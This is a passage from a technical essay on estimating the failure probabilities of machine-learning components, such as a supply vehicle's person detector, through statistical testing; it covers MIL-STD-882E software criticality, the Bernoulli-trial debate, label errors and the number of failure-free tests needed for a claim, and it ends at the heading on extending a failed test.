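# Estimating failure probabilities of machine-learning components through statistical testing

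## Why MIL-STD-882E gives software no failure probability

A failure probability measures how often a part of a system will fail when it is needed. Engineers estimate it for brakes, valves and relays from test records and years of service. They are much more reluctant to do this for software, and MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, reflects that reluctance.

Machine-learning components have reopened the question of whether software can be given a failure probability. The behaviour of these components comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An example is an image detector that learned to find people from many thousands of labelled photographs. Engineers can run such a detector on thousands or millions of test images and count its mistakes, so it seems possible to estimate how often it fails. An uncrewed supply vehicle that drives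 between depots might use a camera and a person detector, which must make the vehicle stop when someone is in its path. How often will the detector fail to do so, and what could an estimate from testing contribute to judging whether the vehicle is safe enough to use?

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), gives a method for finding a military system's hazards, judging their risks and reducing them. It covers hardware and software from design to disposal. If a contract requires the standard without naming specific tasks, only sections 3 and 4, which contain the definitions and general requirements, are mandatory. The appendices are guidance.

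The standard defines a mishap as an unintended event, or series of events, that kills or injures people, makes them ill through their work, damages or destroys property or equipment, or harms the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. If the supply vehicle runs into a soldier, the collision is the mishap, and the hazard is a heavy vehicle moving under its own control where people walk.

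Risk combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen. Severity has four categories:

- Catastrophic (1): death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical (2): permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million.
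- Marginal (3): an injury or illness that costs one or more working days, reversible moderate environmental impact, or a loss of at least $100,000 but less than $1 million.
- Negligible (4): an injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal environmental impact, or a loss of less than $100,000.

A collision with a person could kill, so the vehicle's hazard is Catastrophic.

The standard defines six probability levels, A to F, each described in words. For example, a Frequent mishap is likely to occur often in the life of an item, and a Remote one is unlikely but possible. Level F, Eliminated, is for hazards that are no longer present, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot move a mishap to that level. Appendix A gives example numbers for the other five levels. The table below lists those numbers with the risk level that the standard's matrix assigns to each combination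 of severity and probability.

| Probability level | Example number (Appendix A) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | below 10⁻¹, down to 10⁻² | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | below 10⁻², down to 10⁻³ | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | below 10⁻³, down to 10⁻⁶ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
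| E Improbable | below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | none | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium, however unlikely the mishap, unless the designers eliminate the hazard. Before the program exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official with the proper authority must accept the risk. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also formally concur.

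The Probable and Occasional levels each cover a factor of ten, while Remote covers a factor of a thousand. The numbers also have meaning only for a specified exposure, because the frequency in Appendix A is the actual or expected number of mishaps during that exposure. The exposure may be the life of one item, a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service.

The choice of exposure can change the result. Suppose the supply vehicle hit two people per million miles and each vehicle lasted 20,000 miles. The probability per mile is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious. The probability over the life of one vehicle is about 0.04, which is Probable, and the risk is High, even though the danger to people on the road is the same. The standard doesn't prescribe a single denominator, but it requires a program to document every numerical definition of probability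 that it uses.

### The exception for software

For hazards in general, the Department of Defense considers "appropriate and representative quantitative data" on how often a hazard occurs "generally preferable to qualitative analysis" (section 4.3.3). Engineers use the verbal descriptions when they have no such data.

Section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E makes an exception for software, whose risk assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". The standard explains that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on historical data. It adds that software is generally specific to its application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability.

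The vehicle's brake actuator may be a catalogue part with thousands of copies in service on other vehicles. Those copies wear and corrode at different speeds, and their maintenance records yield a failure rate that applies, with some adjustment, to the next vehicle. The software that commands the brakes has no such records if a team wrote it for this vehicle alone. A fault in it is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Another program's failure record gives little indication of how often that will happen.

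The department does not deny that software has a failure probability, a point on which engineers disagree. It calls determining one "difficult at best", not impossible, and its remarks about history and hardware concern particular ways of estimating, which leaves room for others. Section 4.4 is still binding. Smith (2012), in a conference briefing on the software provisions titled *MIL-STD-882E*, listed it as part of the mandatory system safety process.

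### Criticality in place of probability

MIL-STD-882E uses the software's degree of control over the hardware in place of a failure probability. Engineers identify the software functions that matter to safety and assign each to one of five software control categories.

Category 1, Autonomous, is for software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else can detect an error and intervene to prevent a mishap. In category 2, Semi-Autonomous, the software also controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Category 2 also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately. Category 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant, includes software whose commands another control entity must complete, in a system with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. Category 4, Influential, covers information that operators use to make decisions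 but need not act on to avoid a mishap. Software in category 5 has no safety impact.

The control category and the severity of the possible mishap together give the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
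| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The person detector belongs in category 1 if nothing backs it up, because the vehicle keeps going when the detector misses someone and there is no driver to brake. If the designers add a separate radar that can stop the vehicle in time without the detector, the detector could move to category 2. Its index would stay at 1, however, because the possible mishap is Catastrophic. To reach index 2, the design would need the redundant, independent safeguards of category 3.

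The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and testing the software must undergo. At index 1 the program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing. Engineers find the details of these tasks in other documents, such as the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

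If a program leaves any of these tasks unspecified or incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to system risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 or Low at index 4. The program manager then decides whether to fund the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk at that level. A program can therefore record a High contribution because evidence is missing, without having found that the software fails often.

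The criticality matrix looks much like the risk matrix, but the Department of Defense warns that the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk". It does not account for how likely a software-caused mishap is. A low index number means that the program must put more resources into analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. The person detector would have index 1 when its designers proposed it, before anyone had trained it, and would still have index 1 after ten years without an accident if its role in the vehicle stayed the same.

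Once the program has completed the tasks, it still has to judge what their results mean for risk. Appendix B offers example criteria for software defects, which don't use a probability either. They rate a defect by the safeguards that remain between it and a mishap. A defect rates High if it can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, or if no independent interlock remains to prevent one. The rating is Serious if one working interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain.

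These criteria suit a fault that a programmer can find and repair. They fit a trained detector less well, because any realistic detector will miss some people. If the program counts each miss as a defect and the vehicle has no backup, a detector that misses one person in ten and one that misses one in a million both rate High, so the rating doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### The standard in 2026

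The 2012 edition remains current, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of 27 September 2023 as the active version. The change carried out part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. In another briefing, DeLuca and Vega describe additions to the foreword and a new definition of civilian harm.

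A larger revision has been under discussion for years. In 2021 the department chartered a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it with references to such standards. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023), a conference briefing, covered the group's work in 2022 and 2023 and its next steps. DeLuca and Vega reported that a technical team had identified 62 gaps by October 2024. If the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments, with a revision G to follow.

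No revision F appears to have come out by December 2026. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to 882E and its High risk level in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026.

Green, giving a personal view in a 2023 conference briefing, noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page lists autonomous systems and artificial intelligence among the reasons the discipline needs further development.

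### Machine-learning components and statistical testing

The standard defines software as a combination of computer instructions and computer data. A trained detector consists of both, so section 4.4 applies to it. However, the prescribed tasks produce a different balance of evidence for a detector than for other programs.

Most of the detector's code consists of general instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and it would look much the same if the detector had learned to find trucks. The detector distinguishes a person from a bush using its weights, often millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them and list the people it will miss. Code analysis, which only index 1 requires, is therefore much less useful here than it would be for a hand-written braking routine. Requirements analysis has a related problem, since no one can write down every way a person may appear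 to a camera.

Tests, on the other hand, are cheap and put no one at risk. Without using a vehicle, a computer can run the detector on a very large set of labelled inputs, for which people have already recorded the right answers, such as images with every person marked. It then compares the detector's output with the labels. A new detector has no service history, but its developers can quickly give it a long test history, which is directly relevant to the department's complaint about missing data. However, that history applies only to one version of the detector. Retraining changes the weights, and the new version may fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

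Statistical testing turns such a history into a probability. Testers run the component on randomly drawn demands to estimate its probability of failure or set an upper bound on it. A demand is an occasion on which the component must act correctly, which for the vehicle is an encounter with a person in its path. A failure is a demand on which the component does not do what safety requires, so a detector that recognises the person too late for the vehicle to stop has failed. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a demand drawn at random from operational use ends in failure. If testers draw 10,000 such encounters and the detector fails on three, their simplest estimate is 3 in 10,000. Another sample of 10,000 might have produced one failure or six, so they may also report an upper bound with a confidence level. A 95% confidence level means that the procedure would give a correct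 bound 95% of the time if they repeated it many times.

Statistical testing draws inputs at random from operational use, while in a search for faults, testers pick the inputs most likely to cause failures. Searching for faults is a good way to improve a detector, but the failure rate on hand-picked hard cases does not estimate the failure rate in use. The tests suggested in Appendix B of MIL-STD-882E include regression testing, out-of-bounds testing and tests of failure modes and their effects, but not random sampling from operational use.

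A program could still submit a failure probability estimated from tests, because under Appendix B, risk assessment generally rests on both quantitative and qualitative judgement and evidence. But that probability would describe failures of the detector, whereas the risk matrix requires the probability of a mishap. The program would also still have to complete the level of rigor tasks. It may seek formal approval for its own version of the criticality matrix, but the guidance in Appendix B is that any such version should meet or exceed the standard's level of rigor.

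## What a failure probability means for a deterministic model

A trained image detector with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. If it misses a soldier in a photograph, it will miss that soldier every time it runs on that photograph. Since nothing inside the detector happens by chance, it isn't obvious what a failure probability of 3 in 10,000 could describe.

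### Where the chance comes from

The chance lies in which demand arrives. Nobody knows in advance whom the supply vehicle will meet, in what light or in what posture, and the detector fails on some of these encounters and succeeds on the rest. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the total probability of the demands on which it fails:

pfd = Σ P(d) × F(d)

The sum runs over every possible demand d. P(d) is the probability that the next demand in real use will be d, and F(d) is 1 if the component fails on d and 0 if it does not. P is the operational profile, the probability distribution of demands in real use. Suppose, unrealistically, that the vehicle could meet only four demands:

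| Demand | P(d) | F(d) | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing, daylight | 0.9000 | 0 | 0 |
| Person standing, dusk | 0.0917 | 0 | 0 |
| Person lying down, daylight | 0.0080 | 0 | 0 |
| Person lying down, dusk | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0003 |

The detector always responds the same way to a given demand, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.0003. If the vehicle moved to a depot where the demand that the detector fails on made up 1% of encounters, the pfd would rise to 0.01 without any change to the detector. A failure probability therefore describes a component in a particular use, and tests can estimate it only if the test demands follow the same distribution as the demands in that use.

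In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) defined a trained network's failure probability as the same sum. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that if the inputs follow the operational profile and every wrong answer counts equally, this probability equals what machine-learning researchers call generalisation error, the network's expected share of wrong answers on new inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the term "probability of misclassification per random input" and replaces the sum with an integral.

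Engineers often call software failures "systematic" to contrast them with the random failures of hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argued that people wrongly take the word to mean that software needs no probabilities. The word correctly describes the fault, but nobody can predict when the circumstances that trigger the fault will recur. Littlewood cited data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each be triggered about once in 5,000 years. Such a fault affects only demands with a tiny total probability.

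### The dispute over Bernoulli trials

To estimate a pfd from a count of failures, testers usually treat the demands as a Bernoulli process. This is a series of independent trials, like coin tosses, that each succeed or fail with the same probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, called this model "fundamentally flawed" for software. They accepted that an execution either succeeds or fails, but denied that the chance of success is generally the same each time. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, and Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied within months.

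Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter at each execution. It works 65,535 times, then the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong, so the long run of successes has given false confidence. Ladkin replied that they had not defined a trial. A trial needs a defined starting state, and programmers commonly reset a program's memory so that earlier calculations cannot affect later ones. If the counter is reset to zero before each execution, it never wraps round. Otherwise, Ladkin agrees that the executions are not Bernoulli trials.

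Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already suggested treating all the inputs between resets as a single input when software is not reset after each execution. This keeps the model applicable but reduces the number of trials. If the program performs 65,536 executions between resets, they make up one trial, so 65,535 correct outputs do not complete even one. The same reasoning applies to Daniels and Tudor's complaint that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives little evidence about one copy running for longer. Ladkin considers a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies to be practically the same, which is true if nothing carries over from one trial to the next.

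Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen it run for 35,040 hours without failure, through 28 February 2020, and then fail the next day. Littlewood and Strigini called this a textbook sampling mistake, because the test should have covered all the dates on which the program would run. A tester who knows that the program reads the date can set the clock forward to test those dates.

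However, Daniels and Tudor also warned that it is very hard to identify everything a program depends on in its environment, and the replies don't remove that difficulty. Ladkin gives the example of a ship's radar that stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea. The manufacturer then told them that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS timing. For a person detector, the camera's temperature could be a hidden input of this kind, because it affects the noise in the image.

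Daniels and Tudor point out that faults cluster in some components. In a numerical library written in Fortran, about 80% of the components had no known defects. Finding one defect in a component is therefore a reason to expect more there. Ladkin could not see what this had to do with the Bernoulli model, and for randomly drawn demands that seems right. The pfd depends on the total probability of the demands that cause failure, not on how many components contain the faults. Clustering does matter when similar demands arrive one after another, because failures may then come in runs.

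Random sampling answers most of these objections for tests. If testers draw each demand independently from the operational profile and reset the component before each one, every trial has the same probability of failure, the pfd, and no outcome affects another. The objections are stronger against records of past service, which Daniels and Tudor feared industry would come to rely on. Demands in service are not drawn independently. For example, a vehicle that meets ten people in an hour usually meets them all in the same weather.

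Littlewood and Strigini find the Bernoulli assumptions plausible for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands. The software-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than 10⁻³, which engineers eventually demonstrated by statistical testing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, regard independence as at best an approximation for classifiers in autonomous vehicles. In the scenario they calculated, assuming independence gave the most optimistic result, because an unreliable classifier can succeed many times in a row during a long spell of easy conditions.

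Daniels and Tudor allow that the Bernoulli model might suit a simple software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. The network in many image detectors also keeps no such memory, so it resembles that interlock more than most software does.

### DO-178C and IEC 61508

Standards bodies are also divided. RTCA's guidance for software in civil aircraft, DO-178C, assigns software a level according to how serious its failure would be. In passages that Daniels and Tudor quote, RTCA states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. RTCA gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting reliability because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

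Those methods use measures of development, such as the program's structure or the rate at which developers find defects. The quoted passage does not mention random testing of the finished program, so it is weaker evidence against statistical testing than it first appears.

By contrast, IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at the highest of its four safety integrity levels. One annex tabulates how many failure-free demands each level would need. The two standards differ less in practice. Ladkin and Littlewood note that IEC 61508 recommends development methods but does not require developers to demonstrate the reliability that a level implies for their software. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated it.

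Daniels and Tudor cited aviation's safety record to defend relying on development methods. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and no aircraft loss in passenger service had been attributed to software that met DO-178C or its predecessor but failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini answered that this was itself a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. It also relied on years of service, whereas Daniels and Tudor were proposing a way to show that software is safe before it enters service. Both sides accept that testing cannot establish in advance the failure rates required of some aircraft systems, around 10⁻⁹ per hour.

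Daniels and Tudor instead prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. These methods are of limited help with a person detector because it has no complete specification. Aviation may also be changing its position for machine learning. Pai expects regulators to require numerical safety targets for learned components in addition to a set level of development rigor.

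### Chance in the world and uncertainty about it

For one version of the detector and one operational profile, the pfd is a fixed but unknown number. If the detector fails 3 of 10,000 randomly drawn encounters, its pfd might be 0.0002 or 0.0006. An assessor would learn more about the pfd from another 90,000 tests, but the tests would not change it. Retraining can change the pfd, perhaps for the better, while leaving the assessor with less knowledge of it.

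In the statement "we are 95% confident that the pfd is below 0.001", the 0.001 is therefore a bound on how often the detector fails, and the 95% describes the strength of the evidence for that bound. Ladkin describes the two most common interpretations of probability. In the frequentist interpretation, a probability is the proportion of times an event would occur in unlimited repetitions. The pfd is such a proportion, and the 95% is how often the testing procedure would give a correct bound. In the Bayesian interpretation, a probability expresses someone's judgement, updated with evidence, so an assessor can assign probabilities to possible values of the pfd.

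Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the pfd with a tester's estimate of it. When a tester finds a defect and expects more, the estimate rises but the pfd does not change. Daniels and Tudor also suggest that the reliability of software is either 1 or 0. That is true of a deterministic program's response to a single demand, but it does not measure how often failing demands arrive.

### Defining a failure of the person detector

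Testers of the supply vehicle need a definition of failure that any two of them would apply the same way. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A delay of half a second before the brakes act adds 5 metres, and the designers want the vehicle to stop 5 metres short of the person. The stop signal must therefore come while the person is at least 20 metres away.

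The detector begins to look for people at 32 metres. The vehicle covers the next 12 metres in 1.2 seconds, and in that time a camera running at ten frames per second takes 12 frames. To avoid stopping for every flicker in an image, the component sends the stop signal only once it has found the person in six of the 12 frames.

A demand is then an encounter in which a person is in the vehicle's path and in the camera's view throughout those 12 frames. The component fails on a demand if it has not sent the stop signal by the time the vehicle is 20 metres from the person. Finding the person only at 15 metres is therefore a failure, but drawing a slightly crooked box around the person at 30 metres is not, even though it would count as an error on some image benchmarks.

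This definition leaves out people who step into the road 10 metres ahead, since no detector could stop the vehicle in time. The vehicle's designers must reduce the risk to them in other ways, such as by lowering its speed near buildings. A false alarm, in which the vehicle stops for nobody, is a different event with its own probability. Salako and Muhammad show that pooling missed dangers and false alarms into one count can lead an assessor to conclusions that are far too optimistic, even with a method meant to be cautious.

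### Frames, encounters and missions

The 12-frame window and the six-detection rule come from Pai's study of a braking system that uses a network to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai started from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation and calculated the per-image performance needed to meet it. If the network misses a sign in one image with probability 0.1, and misses are independent across images, the number of misses in 12 images follows a binomial distribution. The system fails if there are at least seven misses, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

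Successive frames are not independent, though, because they show the same person in the same coat against the same wall. A detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. If it missed one person in ten in every frame and never missed anyone else, its miss rate per frame would still be 0.1, but it would fail in one encounter in ten.

The miss rate per frame alone only loosely limits the failure probability per encounter. At a miss rate of 0.1, an encounter has 1.2 missed frames on average, and a failure requires at least seven. The failure probability per encounter could be zero, if no encounter had more than six misses, or as high as 1.2 ÷ 7, about 0.17. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, and uses the binomial model only to set requirements, not to verify that a finished system meets them.

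The table below shows how the result of one hypothetical test changes with the unit. Testers run 10,000 encounters, grouped into 200 missions of 50 encounters each.

| Unit | Number tested | Failures | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame that shows a person | 120,000 | 12,000 | 0.1 |
| Encounter | 10,000 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| Mission of 50 encounters | 200 | 3 | 0.015 |

Quoting 0.1 would make the detector look hopeless, and treating the 120,000 frames as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Salako and Muhammad similarly count each decision by a classifier, rather than each camera sample that feeds it, as one demand.

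The per-mission failure probability is useful to a commander deciding whether to send out one vehicle, but it depends on the number of people along the route. With 50 encounters and a pfd of 0.0003, the chance of at least one failure is at most 50 × 0.0003, or 0.015. That limit holds even if failures come in groups. If two of the three failures had happened on the same foggy mission, only two of the 200 missions would have contained a failure, a rate of 0.01.

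For the person detector, the most useful unit is the encounter, because each encounter is one occasion when the vehicle must stop. Assessors can also combine the failure probability per encounter with the number of encounters expected on any route.

### Why accuracy is a different measure

Developers usually report accuracy or a similar average over a whole set of images. If only 1% of the vehicle's frames show a person, a detector that never reports anyone is right on 99% of frames and fails on every demand.

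Leaving out the empty frames helps, but an average over all the people in the remaining images still gives someone 200 metres away, whom the vehicle can safely ignore for now, the same weight as someone at 25 metres. It also does not show whether the misses are spread singly over many encounters or concentrated in a few. To obtain a pfd, testers must select the demands that matter for safety, weight them by how often they occur in use and apply the definition of failure to each.

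### Errors in the labels

Testers can count failures only if they know the right answers. Ladkin and Littlewood say that for a statistical evaluation, testers must detect every failure and record none that did not happen. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, observed that most analyses assume perfect detection, although it is rare in practice. If testers noticed only 80% of failures, the failure rate they observed would on average be 80% of the true rate.

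People who label images by hand overlook some objects. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes. The images had 896 labelled pedestrians, and the recheck found between 42 and 683 more whom the original labels had missed entirely. The lower figure counts only people at least 40 pixels tall whom the new annotators clearly agreed on, outside regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled. The higher figure includes small, doubtful and deliberately excluded cases.

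Other datasets have similar gaps. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts look for unlabelled objects in samples from four datasets. The original labels lacked 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, again counting KITTI's excluded regions. After extensive relabelling, 3.8% to 11.6% were still missing. The new labels changed the detectors' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Such datasets can therefore still help a developer choose between two detectors, but they are a poor basis for estimating an absolute failure probability.

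Missing labels limit how small a miss rate testers can measure. If u is the share of people without a label, then:

true miss rate = (1 − u) × miss rate for labelled people + u × miss rate for unlabelled people

An ordinary test measures the miss rate only for labelled people. Penquitt and colleagues carefully relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, then estimated from a sample of 200 images that about 0.5% of pedestrians might still be unlabelled. With u at 0.005, a detector that found every labelled person could have a true miss rate from 0 to 0.005. The upper end is about 17 times the 0.0003 in the example, although the 0.0003 is per encounter, not per image.

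The upper end is also plausible, because people who are hard for an annotator to see, such as those who are small or partly hidden, are often hard for a detector to see too. When both miss the same person, the test records no failure. Finding these hidden failures would mean checking everything the test recorded as a success. Labeling errors in the other direction, such as marking a signpost as a person, do less damage. The test counts a miss when the detector correctly reports no person there, but testers can recheck each recorded failure and remove the mistake.

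Software can help with that check, but much of it starts from the output of detectors, so it cannot flag a person whom no detector found. In tests by Penquitt and colleagues, even the best of these methods missed up to 66% of the label errors.

Records from real driving also may not show whether an intervention was necessary, a problem Salako and Muhammad describe for a safety monitor that can intervene. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the reconstruction may be wrong. Testers of the supply vehicle can avoid much of this by staging encounters with dummies, since they then know what was in the road without relying on a label. Labelling whole encounters also helps, because an annotator who misses a person in one frame may notice them in the next.

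### Models with random outputs or memory

Some models choose their outputs partly at random. A language model, for example, usually draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The definition of the pfd stays the same for these models, except that F(d) becomes the probability of failure on demand d, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model fails on a certain demand in one run out of ten, F(d) is 0.1.

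The Bernoulli model still applies if each trial uses a newly drawn demand and new random numbers. Repeating a demand is less informative than drawing a new one. Running 100 demands 100 times each gives 10,000 results but only 100 draws from the operational profile, and may miss a class of difficult demands. Testers must also use the same sampling settings as in operation, because a setting that makes the outputs more varied can change the pfd.

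Memory has a greater effect, because it changes what counts as a demand. Many vehicles use a tracker, which combines the current frame with earlier ones to follow a person who passes behind a tree. The current frame alone therefore doesn't determine whether the tracker succeeds or fails. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a similar case, a safety function that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It must store earlier readings, but the same series of readings always produces the same response, so the whole series can serve as the demand.

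If the tracker uses only the 12 frames of the encounter, each encounter can still count as one demand. If it keeps information for the whole mission, either the tracker must be reset before each encounter, in operation as well as in tests, or each mission must count as one demand. In the second case, the 10,000 encounters in the example would provide only 200 trials.

A model that keeps learning during use is harder to assess, because its weights, and therefore its pfd, may change after any encounter. Testing a copy before deployment estimates the model's pfd only at the time of the test. To estimate how it will perform later, testers would have to include the learning in the trial by starting many copies from the same state and running each through a separately drawn period of use.

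## How many tests a rare-failure claim requires

Suppose the designers of the supply vehicle want to show that the person detector fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. Testers draw 100 encounters at random, and the detector handles all of them correctly. This is weak evidence, because a detector that fails on average once in 100 encounters would also handle all 100 correctly more than a third of the time.

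### Tests without a failure

If the detector's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, it gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim that the pfd is below p choose n large enough that a detector no better than p would probably fail at least once. At confidence level C, such a detector may pass with probability 1 − C at most, so they solve

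(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

and obtain

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 10⁻³ and 95% confidence, the required number of encounters is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 encounters without a failure. The table gives the number for other claims.

| Claim: pfd below | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
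| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many tests again, but a claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/p. Equivalently, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the pfd is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". The same arithmetic works for a failure rate, with hours or miles in place of tests.

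The rule is well known in medicine, where a new treatment may have caused no complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. The textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is useless when there are no failures, because both the estimate and the standard error are then zero.

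Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, often to support much weaker claims. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), for example, the formula gives a minimum of 45 test cases to claim a violation rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

### Tests with some failures

Daniels and Tudor wrote that the statistical models require a test with no failures, so testers who see one must start again. This is true of the formula above, but a more general one allows for failures as long as nobody changes the software. If the detector fails r times in n encounters, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

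Σ (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 1 − C, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r

The left side is the probability of r or fewer failures. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, a claim that the pfd is below p needs about 4.74/p tests if one of them fails, 6.30/p if two fail and 7.75/p if three fail.

In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters with three failures, the simplest estimate of the pfd was 0.0003. The 95% upper bound is 7.75 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0008, so the test supports the claim of 10⁻³.

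Some other valid bounds are far too loose for rare failures. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compares several bounds in simulated samples of 200 cases with a true error rate of 10%. The exact bound averaged 0.143, while the Hoeffding bound, a simple formula common in machine learning, averaged 0.187. The gap grows as failures become rarer. To support a pfd of 10⁻³ with no failures, the Hoeffding bound would require about 1.5 million encounters, compared with 2,995 for the exact bound.

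### The risk of rejecting a good detector

A detector that meets the claim can still fail the test, because the confidence level limits only the chance that a bad detector passes. If the detector's true pfd is 10⁻⁴, ten times better than the claim, it passes the 2,995-encounter test with probability 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or 74%. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, twice as good as the claim, it passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a pfd of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost 60 times better than the claim.

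Testers can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. A detector with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of passing each of the tests below.

| Failures allowed | Encounters | Chance of passing if the pfd is 10⁻⁴ | Chance of passing if the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 46% |
| 9 | 15,702 | over 99.9% | 73% |

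A failure-free test supports a claim with the fewest encounters, but the detector may well fail it unless its true failure rate is far below the claimed rate. A team that expects the true rate to be only slightly lower should plan for several times as many encounters.

### Extending a failed test

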